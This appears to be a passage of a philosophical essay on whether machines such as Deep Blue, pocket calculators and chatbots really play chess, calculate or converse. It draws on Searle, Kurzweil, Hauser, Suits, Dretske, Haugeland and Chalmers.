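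The items on this list don't all matter equally. Kasparov could have played just as well without thinking about earlier matches, and blindfold players don't look at a board. Planning and trying to find a good move seem closer to what playing is. Deep Blue's search also ended in a good move, so a reader who thinks it played chess will want to know why that search doesn't count as trying. Searle answers that Kasparov's activity was conscious, or at least consisted of conscious and unconscious thoughts about chess. He states this contrast with Deep Blue but doesn't argue that the word "playing" requires consciousness or such thoughts.

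Searle's account of the machine is mostly a good summary of game-tree search. Deep Blue gave a low score to a final position in which it had lost its queen, and the score also depended on factors such as how many moves were available and how the pawns were arranged.

Searle says that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, while a good human player might consider a few hundred in all. Citing press reports, he says it searched twelve levels deep, or six moves by each side, and up to forty moves in some positions. He also repeats IBM's claim that its scoring used about 8,000 factors, and complains that the company was secretive about the details. These figures are secondhand, but his argument does not depend on their exact values.

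Searle's description makes Deep Blue's search sound more like plain counting than it was. With thirty legal moves in each position, twelve levels give 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, lines of play. At 200 million a second, the machine would have needed more than eighty years to examine them all. It could search that deep during a game only by skipping most of the branches, which Searle leaves out. Skipping branches is also mechanical, however, so the omission doesn't damage his claim that the machine understood nothing.

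Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was thinking. Searle asks what it could have been thinking about. He says it wasn't thinking about chess or numbers, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess positions or that some of them stood for numbers. To the machine, he says, they could have stood for baseball plays, dance steps or nothing at all.

Searle then gives his own version of the chess room, which he calls the Chess Room Argument. A man who can't play chess is locked in a room and receives symbols that represent chess positions but mean nothing to him. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols back. If the programmers wrote the book well, he will win games, and the people outside will say that he understands chess and is a good player. Searle says they are totally mistaken, because the man understands nothing of chess, and no other computer can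 understand it just by running the same program.

The argument is a simpler form of Puccetti's, and it is also about understanding. Searle himself says that the man will win chess games, and it is hard to see how he could win if nobody on his side is playing. The people outside claim that the man understands chess and that he is a good player. Searle rejects both claims together, without saying whether the second is a separate mistake.

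Elsewhere in the review, Searle comes closer to the bold conclusion. He describes Deep Blue as going through electrical processes "that we can interpret as 'beating the world champion at chess'", and he says the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. The engineers deserve credit for the machine, but it doesn't follow that they were the ones playing, since they had built it to choose the moves during the game.

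Searle also compares Deep Blue with a football-carrying steel robot that no human can tackle. Such a robot, he says, would mean nothing for human football, and Deep Blue means no more for human chess. He makes the same point with a pocket calculator, which can beat any mathematician at arithmetic without injuring human dignity. These comparisons explain why we can learn little about human thought from Deep Blue's victory. But the steel robot really would carry the ball down the field, whatever else it lacked. A critic could say that Deep Blue likewise really did checkmate its opponent or force him to resign, and that the chess reply amounts to no more than this.

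Kurzweil had pointed out that some machines work differently, using networks of simple processors loosely modeled on the brain. Searle thinks this changes nothing, because a result in the theory of computation implies that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that such a network can. If the Chinese room argument is sound, it follows that a network can't gain understanding merely from what it computes, but this doesn't rule out its gaining understanding from its other physical powers. By Searle's own distinction, a symbol machine that reproduces the network's results may only be simulating it.

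### Kurzweil's third category

Kurzweil replied the next month in a letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's response. He complained that Searle had attributed to him the opposite of his view about chess. He said he had discussed Deep Blue to show how differently people and current machines approach the game. Searle answered by quoting the book, where Kurzweil writes that Deep Blue "was indeed thinking through the implications of each move and countermove", while Kasparov had little time to think. The quotation supports Searle, although Kurzweil had introduced it cautiously with "One could say".

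The more important dispute is about simulation. Searle had written in the review that nobody could stuff a pizza into a computer running a perfect simulation of digestion and expect it to digest the pizza. Kurzweil agreed, but said that a properly designed artificial stomach could. He said he had never meant mere simulations of the brain, but a third category, "functionally equivalent re-creation", which would reproduce the brain's causal powers in other materials. His examples were existing devices that replace parts of the brain's function in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease.

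Searle denied that this is a third category. "What exactly functions to do exactly what?" he asked. A machine that functions to produce behavior like that of a conscious being is a simulation, and one that functions to cause consciousness is a duplicate. His pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing answers to sums, and better at it, but not in producing the conscious thoughts he has while doing them.

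Searle is right that the phrase is ambiguous, and the artificial stomach supports his argument more than Kurzweil's. It digests pizza because it has acids or something that works like them, and a program alone could not digest anything. Searle did not object to artificial brains of that kind.

But his question has an easy answer for chess. Deep Blue functions to produce moves in reply to an opponent's moves, and it did this at least as well as Kasparov. Chess also differs from digestion. A computer that simulates a stomach can't digest a real pizza, but a chess computer can take a real opponent's move and return one that the opponent has to deal with. Whether this counts as simulating or duplicating a chess player depends on which of the player's powers is meant. Deep Blue duplicates the power to win games but, if Searle is right, none of the conscious thinking that Kasparov used to win his.

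Kurzweil made two further objections to the Chinese room that don't apply well to chess. He said that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that didn't understand language. But a chess opponent can only make moves, so a machine that can't say what a pawn is can play for years without being exposed. Kurzweil also said that the man would need millions of years to carry out a program for Chinese. Searle replied that he had never supposed a man could really do it, and that the example only illustrates what symbols can't do by themselves. A man would also be far too slow to match Deep Blue. At one minute per position, he would need about 380 years to do what Searle says it did in one second. But a person can work through a much simpler chess program by hand, as Turing's paper machine shows, so the chess room doesn't require anything impossible.

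### The systems reply applied to chess

Kurzweil's main objection was the systems reply in computing terms. He wrote that the man is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding is spread over the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Similarly, Kurzweil understands English, but none of his neurons does. Searle answered, as he had answered Dennett, that the man can't get from the symbols to their meanings, so the whole computer can't either.

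For chess, the systems reply is that the man in the room doesn't know the game but the man, the book and the paper together do. Several of the 1980 commentaries make this more plausible. Donald Walter, a brain researcher, pointed out that neither the metal strip in a thermostat nor the furnace keeps a house at the right temperature by itself, although the two together do. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky argued that the man's answers about himself tell us only about the man. He says no when someone asks him in English whether he knows Chinese, but the room answers yes when someone asks it in Chinese. Similarly, the man in the chess room could be unable to answer a question about the position even though the room replies to a move with an excellent one.

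Searle replies, as he does in the Chinese case, that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know that he was playing chess. Wilensky replied that one system can contain another that has abilities the first lacks. For example, a computer's circuits can't sort a list until someone gives them a program that can. Likewise, the man might contain a system that is a chess player even though he is not one himself.

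Two other commentators, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, accused Searle of assuming that no other mind could exist in his head without his knowing it. Searle replied that, for all he knew, one could. He assumed only that someone who doesn't know what any Chinese word means doesn't understand Chinese, and that the memorized program has no way of learning what the words mean. The disagreement is therefore about meaning rather than about where one person's mind ends.

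Searle's assumption is harder to defend for chess. The Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to something outside the room, which the man's rules never put him in touch with. But a piece of wood, a bottle top or a string of letters is a bishop if the players move it as the rules require. If the man has memorized a program that searches for moves, he already knows how each symbol may move and which arrangements end the process. He knows most of what a chess rulebook contains, though he doesn't realize it. It is less clear what further meaning the symbols need before they are about chess.

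Searle could reply that a man who worked all this out would be using his own intelligence, which the program doesn't have. He gave much the same reply to Bruce Bridgeman, a commentator who thought that the man in the Chinese room would soon learn what was going on. A man who has learned that is no longer just running a program. Searle could also point out that the man in his Chess Room might have only a gigantic list pairing positions with moves, which needn't contain the rules. Even a man who knew how every symbol may move might not know that he had an opponent or was supposed to try to win.

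People who say that the whole system understands chess have to assume that handling the symbols correctly, with the right organization, is enough to make them about chess. They can't show this by pointing to the room's good moves, because Searle's example stipulates good moves without understanding. Searle has to assume that no such organization is enough, even in a game where the pieces have only the role the rules give them. To say that the system doesn't even play chess, he also has to assume that nobody can play it without understanding it. The Chess Room doesn't establish that, because the man inside wins without understanding chess.

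## The view that a machine can play chess without thinking

Someone who loses to a chess program may take the middle view, that it played well but wasn't thinking. Defenders of this view have to explain how a machine can play chess without thinking when people seem to need thought to play. They also have to say what playing a game requires, if not a mind.

### Searle's adding machine

Searle himself seems to take the middle view of arithmetic when he writes in 1980 that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He is explaining why people believed that programs could have minds, and he partly blames a leftover of behaviorism, the doctrine that psychology should study only outward behavior. Because a computer can match a person's answers, people are tempted to suppose that it has the person's mental states too. Searle thinks the temptation should pass once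 they see that a system, such as the adding machine, can have "human capacities in some realm" without any intentionality.

The adding machine example works only if the machine has the capacity to calculate. A machine that merely seemed to calculate would lack both the capacity and a mind, so it wouldn't show that one can exist without the other. So Searle needs the middle view here, at least for sums. He also seems to grant a counterexample to the principle that no simulation is ever the real thing. A laptop that emulates the adding machine carries digits in the same way and gives the same answers, so it is hard to see how it could lack the adding machine's capacity to calculate.

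Other passages in the paper make the concession less clear. Searle lists things people say about artifacts, including that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not divide. He calls these metaphors, which people use because tools are extensions of human purposes, and he thinks they prove nothing about the tools. This is reasonable for "knows how", but he puts "is able" in the same list. If the machine is only metaphorically able to add, its calculating capacities are presumably metaphorical too, and he can't use them as an example in his argument against behaviorism.

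Searle was more consistent in his 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, where he said that people literally compute 2 + 2 = 4 but that a machine does so only relative to an interpretation people give it. A critic can fairly use the 1980 remark against him, but it doesn't show that he held the middle view.

### Hauser's calculator

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser and Rapaport (2005) debate a short argument that challenges the middle view. The philosopher Larry Hauser presented it at a 1991 conference in Chicago. Rapaport, who had defended machine understanding against Searle in 1985, commented on it. Hauser calls his pocket calculator Cal.

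1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Hauser accepts the conclusion that Cal, his pocket calculator, thinks. According to him, Searle and Dretske avoid it by denying that Cal calculates. Defenders of the middle view accept that Cal calculates, so they have to deny that calculating is thinking. Hauser finds it ironic that philosophers used to deny minds to animals because animals can't do mathematics, and now deny minds to machines because machines lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

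Hauser expects critics to say that "calculates" means one thing for Cal and another for people, and considers four things that Cal might lack. One is consciousness. If adding feels like nothing to Cal, perhaps Cal isn't really adding. He replies that nobody can verify anyone else's consciousness, so if this were the test, we would have to doubt whether other people calculate. Searle had answered a similar argument in 1980 by saying that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. That answer also works here. Before people had a reliable test for gold, they mistook other metals for it, but gold was still different from those metals.

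Another common complaint is that computers have no will of their own and do only what people tell them. Hauser says that the only evidence anyone has of being free is a feeling of freedom, which raises the same problem about other minds. Rapaport adds that people are also limited by their physical makeup, and that calculators can do things their makers never deliberately programmed. On many calculators, entering 3, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing the equals key repeatedly gives 9, 27 and 81. This shows that designers can overlook a consequence of their design, but it's hardly evidence that a calculator has a will.

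Hauser takes the complaint about intentionality more seriously. He thinks Searle's version comes close to being about consciousness again, and he prefers Dretske's, which requires causal connections between signs and what they signify. A computer may store a rule that all dogs are animals without the sight or sound of a dog ever having affected it. Hauser's counterexample is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood but wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard. He adds that numbers are an especially bad case for Dretske because nobody perceives the number two. Meaning two by "2" can therefore require at most some ability to count things, and Cal might count key presses. Rapaport doubts that Cal can count key presses, but thinks its buttons, internal states and display are connected well enough.

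A chess program meets Dretske's requirement better than Cal does. When its opponent captures a knight, the program removes the knight from its record of the position; otherwise it would soon attempt an illegal move. If reliable connections of this kind were enough for understanding, the program would understand something about chess. Defenders of the middle view deny that it does, and they can borrow Searle's reply to people who wanted to put the computer inside a robot. He imagined himself inside the robot, handling Chinese symbols that came from a camera and sending out others that moved its arms. He wouldn't know where the symbols came from or what they did, so he would understand no more than before.

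Finally, Cal might lack a range of other mental abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, that adds by the same procedure as Cal. He thinks it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things. He says it is enough that Cal follows a procedure that a person could carry out by hand, and that a person who did so would be calculating.

Defenders of the middle view can accept most of this because they never denied that Cal calculates, which is the claim Hauser mainly uses these replies to defend.

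### Why calculating might not be thinking

Hauser says less about the claim that calculating is thinking. He observes that "thinking" is a general word for many activities, such as judging, inferring and doubting, and he finds it undeniable that calculating is one of them. Rapaport answers that this depends on how much "thinking" includes. In a minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability, so Cal thinks, but that isn't very surprising. In a maximal sense, thinking requires all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test. Calculating isn't enough, since Cal can't set its own problems or interpret its answers, and doesn't know what a number is.

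Hauser replies that a difference in amount isn't a difference in meaning. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He also points out that his cat would fail the Turing test, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. He thinks that because nobody can distinguish two senses of "thinking", Searle and Dretske have to make the surprising claim that calculators don't calculate.

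Rapaport's distinction doesn't help the middle view much, because in his minimal sense Cal does think. But one can deny that calculating is thinking without giving "thinking" two senses. Digging is exercise for people because of how they dig, but an excavator digs without getting any exercise. Calculating may likewise be thinking for people because of how they calculate.

Hauser could object that exercise is an effect of digging on the digger, whereas calculating consists of thinking. That is a fair distinction, but it isn't obvious that he is right about calculating. Arithmetic makes 42 the sum of 27 and 15, and a procedure that reliably gets from those two numbers to their sum seems to be enough for calculating, whether or not anything like thought accompanies it. Hauser's remark that Cal and a person can follow the same procedure supports this view as much as it supports his conclusion.

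The middle view also needs a lower limit on what counts as calculating or playing. Rapaport considers a series of ever simpler calculators. One can only add 2 and 3. Another, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. Rapaport suspects that the limit lies between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that have the answer written on them. That seems right for chess too. A card with a good first move for White printed on it isn't playing White, even if somebody plays the move, because the card does nothing when Black replies.

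Tim van Gelder makes the chess version of Hauser's argument in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), written after Deep Blue's victory. He describes people who dismissed the machine as playing "chess without really thinking", and reports that IBM and Bill Gates held much the same view. Their reasons were that it chose moves mechanically and could do nothing else. Descartes had proposed similar tests for telling a person from a machine, namely whether it could hold a conversation and whether it could do many different kinds of things.

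Van Gelder agrees that the machine would fail those tests, but thinks it was intelligent within chess. He points out that programs use rules of thumb, such as looking first at moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies, to decide which lines of play to skip. Programs had begun to set traps many moves deep, once a human specialty, and Kasparov could no longer reliably tell from the moves whether he was playing a person.

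A rule of thumb can be as mechanical as any other rule, so this evidence won't persuade anyone who thinks that mechanical selection isn't thinking. But van Gelder understands intelligence as working out what to do to achieve one's goals in some domain, and it is hard to deny that a strong chess program has some intelligence in that sense. Defenders of the middle view would do better to say that the machine plays without understanding or experience, because "without thinking" commits them to a narrower use of "thinking" than they need.

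### From chess to conversation

Christophe Denis, a researcher at the Sorbonne, extends the middle view to chatbots. In *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), he argues that a person who talks with a chatbot has a real conversation, even if the chatbot understands nothing. He begins with the familiar contrast between a simulated storm and a computer that really multiplies or plays chess, and asks why conversation should be different from multiplication or chess.

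Denis uses the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier's 2008 distinction between simulating by pretending, as an actor playing a doctor does, and simulating by reproducing some features of a thing, as a weather model does. Two actors whose script tells them which pieces to move may be pretending to play chess, but a chess program isn't. This removes one reason for calling its game fake, though it doesn't show that the game is real.

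For conversation, Denis looks at what happens between the participants. A researcher proposes a hypothesis, the chatbot returns an objection, the researcher disputes it, and the chatbot's next answer takes the criticism into account. A philosophy book can also change a reader's mind, but its text stays the same when the reader objects. Denis concludes that some of the operations that make up a conversation really take place. He adds that a real conversation may contain falsehoods. For example, a chatbot may cite a paper that doesn't exist, and the researcher may check the reference, complain and get a better answer. Similarly, a chess program that plays badly can still really be playing chess.

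The comparison with chess is weaker than Denis suggests. The rules of chess define what a move is, whoever makes it, but no rules define what counts as addressing someone or taking up a point. A bank's telephone menu responds to each of the caller's choices, but few people would call that a conversation. Denis can exclude the menu by requiring that the two sides develop a shared subject and be able to redirect the exchange. But a skeptic will say that a machine without understanding only appears to do these things.

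Denis accepts that a person and a chatbot really influence each other's contributions, but doubts that they share responsibilities as two people would. People who assert or promise something take on commitments, and others can hold them to account. A chatbot can produce the words of a promise or an apology without being responsible for anything. Chess depends much less on such commitments. Once a program's move reaches the server, the move stands, and the program loses if its clock runs out, whether or not it can commit itself to anything.

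### The rules in a rated game

Suppose Ben now plays a program on a chess server that rates games between people and programs. His rating is 1600 and the program's is 1700. By the standard Elo formula, Ben's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or about 0.36, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The program checkmates him. If the server multiplies the difference between his actual and expected scores by 20, he loses about 7 rating points and the program gains the same number. The calculation doesn't depend on what either side was thinking.

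Searle's own early work gives a reason to say that the program made legal moves and won. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he distinguishes rules that regulate something people would do anyway, as table manners regulate eating, from constitutive rules, which make a new activity possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. Constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, a position in which a king is under attack and no legal move can save it counts as checkmate, and checkmate counts as winning.

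When the program sends its last move, the server moves the rook and Ben has no legal reply. Under the rules, the resulting position is checkmate regardless of what either player was thinking. In official play over a board, it does matter whether a player touched a piece deliberately, but on a server, even a move made by a slip of the mouse usually stands.

The phrase "in context C" causes more trouble. The two actors may reach the same final position, but neither wins a game, and the obvious explanation is that neither means to play one. If intentions create the context, perhaps both sides need them. In *Speech Acts*, Searle imagines 22 men who go through all the movements of a football game in a world without the rules of football, and says they aren't playing football. Thirty years later, in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that football games, like money and marriage, "require conscious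 observers and agents in order for them to exist as such".

This remark can mean that there would be no games without conscious people, or that every player has to be conscious. Only the first follows from the comparison with money. Money exists because people accept it, but a bank's computer can really pay a bill while everyone is asleep. Ben intends to play a rated game, and the people who run the server intend to count it. Their intentions seem to provide the context that was missing on the film set. The middle view can therefore still hold that the computer makes legal moves and wins, provided it admits that both depend on a human institution.

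### Wittgenstein's players without a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what this institution contributes. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games. They sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game, even with everything that would normally pass through the players' minds. Anyone watching, he says, would say that they were playing chess. He then imagines the two people yelling and stamping their feet instead, in a pattern that suitable rules could translate into a game of chess, and asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game.

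Being translatable into chess moves isn't enough to make something a game of chess, since a great many things could be translated that way. The people who yell and stamp seem to lack a practice of learning the game, correcting one another's moves and treating certain positions as wins. Wittgenstein says elsewhere in the book that he couldn't even intend to play chess if the technique of the game didn't exist. Ben's opponent meets this requirement. Its moves arrive in ordinary notation, and Ben and the server treat them as moves because that is the established practice, not because someone has found an ingenious way of reading them.

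The example also bears on Searle's contrast between Kasparov, who was thinking about the game, and the machine, which was not. If the mental accompaniments of chess don't turn yelling and stamping into chess, they can't be all that makes Kasparov's activity chess, though they might still be necessary. Wittgenstein thought of a practice as something people are trained in, and the program doesn't take part in chess as a club member does. It can't teach a beginner or argue with an arbiter, but a club member who never did either would still play chess.

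Wittgenstein was more doubtful about calculating machines. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1956), notes published after his death, he asks whether such a machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks across its keys. He adds that mathematical signs must have a use "in mufti", that is, outside mathematics. On this view, the accidental machine shows the marks "500", but it is at least doubtful that it has multiplied anything, even if its parts are identical to those of a machine in a shop.

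This is awkward for anyone who thinks that calculating depends only on what happens inside the machine. It is less awkward for chess, because nobody expects a heap of parts to win a chess game in a world without chess. The middle view may therefore have to explain calculating and playing chess differently, although its defenders usually mention them together.

### Accepting the rules

Bernard Suits set a higher standard for players. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defends the idea that games can be defined, he describes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could simply carry it there. Instead, she accepts rules against carrying it, because those rules make golf possible. Similarly, someone who only wanted a certain arrangement of chess pieces could set it up by hand.

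An ordinary chess program doesn't give up any easier way of winning. It chooses only among the legal moves it generates, so it never declines an illegal one. It has no attitude to the rules, and so no reasons for accepting them. If Suits is right, Ben is playing chess but his opponent isn't.

Suppose the programmers also let the program edit the server's record of the game, so that it could win by moving Ben's king to a worse square, and told it not to. The program would then be more like Suits's golfer, because it would leave an easier way to win unused. But the programmers are the ones who want a game of chess, and only they accept the rule for that reason.

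Suits's definition also makes it harder to say that the program won. A person can lose at solitaire without anyone having beaten her, and Ben might have lost in the same way, to something that plays no more than a deck of cards does. The server credits the program with a win and a higher rating, but a follower of Suits could regard that record as a convenient fiction.

The definition seems too strict for some human players, however. A girl whose father makes her play chess when she would rather be outside might follow the rules only to avoid a scolding. If she checkmated him, most people would say that she played and won. Suits's defenders can answer that she accepts the rules for as long as the game lasts, whatever her reasons for playing. But if they require so little of her attitude, it is less clear why the program's lack of one should matter so much.

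### Playing with a machine

Dretske rejected the middle view in his 1985 paper *Machines and the Mental*. He held that people play games and solve problems with machines, just as they add with them. In his view, what a system does with symbols depends on what the symbols mean to that system, and a computer's symbols mean something only to its users. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly held that symbols are information only if they have some relevance to whatever manipulates them, so computers don't truly deal with numerical information.

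In a passage that Hauser and Rapaport discuss, Dretske writes that if a machine has even the ability to add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". He therefore agrees with Hauser that adding is mental, but avoids Hauser's conclusion by denying that the machine adds. Someone who thinks that adding doesn't require a mind can accept that the machine adds without concluding that it has one.

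Dretske's argument also seems weaker for chess than for sums. The marks "42" on a calculator's screen stand for a number, which is distinct from the marks. But when Ben's opponent sends "Nf3", sending the message is making the move under the server's rules. A machine might therefore be able to make chess moves even if it can't refer to anything.

If somebody is using the machine to play Ben, it is also hard to say who. The programmer may be a weaker player than Ben and unaware of the game, and the owner of the account may be asleep. The same problem arises for Searle's remark that Kasparov's real opponents were Deep Blue's engineers. But this difficulty isn't decisive, because a householder can catch a mouse with a trap while asleep. People say both that she caught the mouse and that the trap did, without feeling they have to choose. Even if the programmer beat Ben in the same sense, the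 program may have beaten him too.

Chess clubs punish players who secretly consult a program during a game, because the moves weren't the player's own. If a program were only a tool that people play with, as they do sums with a pencil, those moves should belong to whoever used it. Dretske could reply by comparing the program to a motor hidden in a racing bicycle. Officials ban the motor because it does the rider's work, but nobody thinks the motor is taking part in the race. The rule against consulting programs shows that the program chooses the moves, but leaves open whether choosing them amounts to playing.

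### Trying to win

Ben is trying to win, but there may be nobody trying to beat him, in the ordinary sense of trying, which includes caring about the result. The programmer isn't following the game, and the program doesn't want to win and won't be disappointed if it loses.

In a thinner sense, the program does try to win. It picks the move that scores highest after Ben's best reply. If a programmer changes one instruction so that it picks the lowest-scoring move instead, it will give away its pieces over the course of a game. Both versions make only legal moves, but only one is set to win. This difference already matters in chess, where servers punish people who deliberately lose to lower their ratings. In the program, the difference lies in how it selects moves, and it exists whether or not the machine feels anything.

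A chess program set to win adjusts to resistance. If its opponent blocks one attack, the program searches again from the new position and may find another. This is much of what people look for when they ask whether a player is trying. But a thermostat responds to changes in temperature in a similar way, so this kind of trying is not evidence of understanding. It also does not show that the program is committed to a plan, since the program may start a fresh search at every move.

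Someone who holds the middle view can still say that the program makes legal moves on all these accounts, except perhaps Dretske's. They can also say that it wins, unless Suits is right that the program is no more a player than a deck of cards. They can say that it tries to win only in the thin sense. If playing a game requires caring about it, or accepting its rules for the game's own sake, then the program didn't play. But the moves and the checkmate would still be real, and the argument against Searle's storm requires only that.

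## Which activities survive being simulated

A chess program can really checkmate its opponent, but a weather program can't get anyone wet. Both programs can run on the same laptop, so the difference must lie in chess and rain themselves. Philosophers have proposed several tests for which activities survive being simulated. The tests give the same answer for rain and nearly the same answer for sums, but for understanding and pain they give different answers or none.

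### Pegs, dominoes and billiard balls

One test is whether an activity needs any particular material. Haugeland (1981) illustrates this in *Semantic engines* with a solitaire game. Pegs fill all but the middle hole of a cross-shaped board with 33 holes. The player jumps one peg over its neighbor into an empty hole, removes the jumped peg, and tries to finish with a single peg in the middle. The game could be played just as well with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board.

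He then describes a game that looks quite different, with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. All the dominoes except D4 begin in the start basket, and the player tries to end with only D4 there. A move takes three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, and switches each to the other basket. It is legal only if the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket.

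The dominoes form the cross-shaped board when laid out in rows by letter and numeral. A domino in the start basket corresponds to a hole with a peg in it, so the first move above is the same as jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3 into D4. Every position in one game has a counterpart in the other, and corresponding moves lead to corresponding positions. Haugeland calls such games formally equivalent. Someone who solves the domino puzzle has also solved the peg puzzle, and it would be odd to call that solution simulated.

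A game can survive being simulated if nothing outside it matters, every position is perfectly definite, and a player can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. Chess meets all three conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), Haugeland calls such systems medium-independent and contrasts chess with billiards. A bishop standing slightly off-center is still on its square, but moving a billiard ball slightly can turn a good shot into a miss. Billiard balls also have to roll, so players can't replace them with bottle tops, as they could chess pieces.

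Medium independence explains why a chess game in a computer's memory is as good as one with wooden pieces, but it is less helpful in deciding whether simulated understanding is real understanding. Haugeland says that politics and courtship aren't self-contained as games are, because almost anything could turn out to be relevant to them. Understanding a story about a burned hamburger seems closer to courtship than to chess in this respect. Haugeland also says that any meanings the pieces of a formal system have are irrelevant to it as a formal system. That makes chess easy to move from one medium to another, but Searle says that meaning is what a program lacks.

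### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

In 1985, Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would be a better name for what AI researchers were after, since they wanted to make real intelligence, not an imitation. He drew on the difference between synthetic and simulated diamonds. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory but is a real diamond because it is a crystal of carbon, while a simulated one may be cut glass.

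Jack Copeland drew a similar contrast between two senses of "simulation" in *Artificial Intelligence: A Philosophical Introduction* (1993). In the first sense, a simulation lacks some essential feature of the original. An actor's death on stage is a simulation in this sense because the actor is still alive. In the second sense, a simulation has every essential feature of the original and differs only in having been made in an unusual way, such as vitamin C that a chemist makes without fruit.

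The simulated storm lacks water, so it is a simulation in Copeland's first sense. The emulated pocket calculator is a simulation in the second sense if we think of it as something that adds, and in the first if we think of it as a piece of plastic.

Where something came from can be part of what makes it genuine. Dennett pointed out in the 1970s that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would still be a fake, whereas any vodka is genuine, whoever makes it. The name Château Latour belongs to the wine of one estate. Few people think that understanding depends on origin in this way, and Searle himself allows that an artificial brain could understand.

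Chemists can settle whether a stone is a diamond because they agree that diamond is crystalline carbon. Nobody has found an equally uncontroversial list of the essential features of understanding. Searle thinks a program lacks at least one of these features, while his opponents think a program could have them all. Copeland's distinction makes their disagreement clear but can't resolve it.

### What stays the same when the parts change

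Chalmers (2012, written in 1993) offers a more exact test in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. The test depends on what he calls a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the effects travel between them.

A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the system's causal topology. Engineers could move the system, stretch it, or replace a small part with another that does the same job. They could also replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one, as long as the same things still depended on one another.

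Flying doesn't survive being simulated, because an airplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air. Digestion doesn't survive either, because if someone gradually replaced the stomach and its contents with metal parts that affected one another in the same pattern, eventually nothing would be breaking down food. Even being a tube of toothpaste doesn't survive, since replacing the toothpaste with peanut butter could leave the causal pattern intact. Chalmers thinks most properties are like these.

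David Chalmers answers Searle's storm example by appealing to causal topology, the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. A suitable simulation has the same causal topology as the thing it models, so it really has all of that thing's organizational invariants, the properties that depend only on causal topology. It only simulates the rest. A simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane because hurricanes need wind, which a causal pattern alone doesn't supply. Whether a simulated mind is a mind then depends on whether mental properties are organizational invariants.

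### Why the right answers aren't enough

The test applies only if the simulation shares the causal topology of the original, which is a much stronger requirement than producing the same output. Chalmers treats a system as a set of components, each with several possible states, and rules that determine each component's next state from the present states of the others and the input from outside. A computer shares the original's causal topology if it has a separate physical element for each component and those elements would reliably change as the rules require, even in situations that never arise.

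Two adding machines show what this excludes. One adds two-digit numbers digit by digit, as the emulated pocket calculator does. The other looks up the answer in a list of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99 and their sums. If a fault stops the first machine from carrying from the units to the tens, it will get 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits add up to 10 or more. A fault in one line of the second machine's list makes only one sum wrong. The parts of the two machines therefore depend on one another in different ways, even though both machines give the same answers when they work correctly.

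The difference hardly matters for addition, and most people would say that both machines add, but Chalmers thinks it matters a great deal for minds. He cites the philosopher Ned Block's giant lookup tables, which could produce intelligent conversation by finding each reply in a list, and accepts that such a system might have no mind. He therefore doesn't want to base the case for AI on the Turing test, which measures only behavior.

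How detailed the match has to be depends on the activity. Haugeland says that a machine imitating another automatic system has to make the same choice in each position, not only have the same legal options, so two chess programs that prefer different moves don't qualify. Matching Kasparov's brain would take far more detail, because Chalmers requires a simulation to capture what causes the behavior, which for a brain probably means the level of neurons or somewhat above. Deep Blue wasn't organized anything like a brain at that level, so even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that Deep Blue had Kasparov's thoughts.

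### Why minds might pass the test

Chalmers divides mental properties into two groups to show that a mind is an organizational invariant. One group, psychological properties, includes belief, learning and perception, and these consist in the role a state plays among other states. Two systems with the same causal topology have the same pattern of roles, so they share these properties almost by definition. He makes an exception for properties that depend on the surroundings. For example, someone who knows that it is raining no longer knows it if the rain stops without her noticing, although nothing inside her has changed.

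The hurt of a pain belongs to the other group, phenomenal properties, which concern how a state feels. Chalmers doubts that a role could define these, so he supports his claim with a thought experiment called Dancing Qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.

1. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences.
2. Engineers could in principle turn the brain into the silicon system gradually, replacing neurons with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs.
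3. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. Say that one sees red where the other sees blue.
4. The engineers install the silicon circuit in the first system as a backup, beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between the two.
5. Flipping the switch changes red to blue and back again, but the person can't notice, because everything she is disposed to think, say or do stays the same.

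Chalmers finds this result absurd and rejects the supposition that led to it. People often miss changes in what they see, but they could usually have spotted them by paying attention, which wouldn't help in this case. If he is right, anything with the brain's causal topology also has the brain's experiences, and a computer could have that topology.

### Eight activities compared

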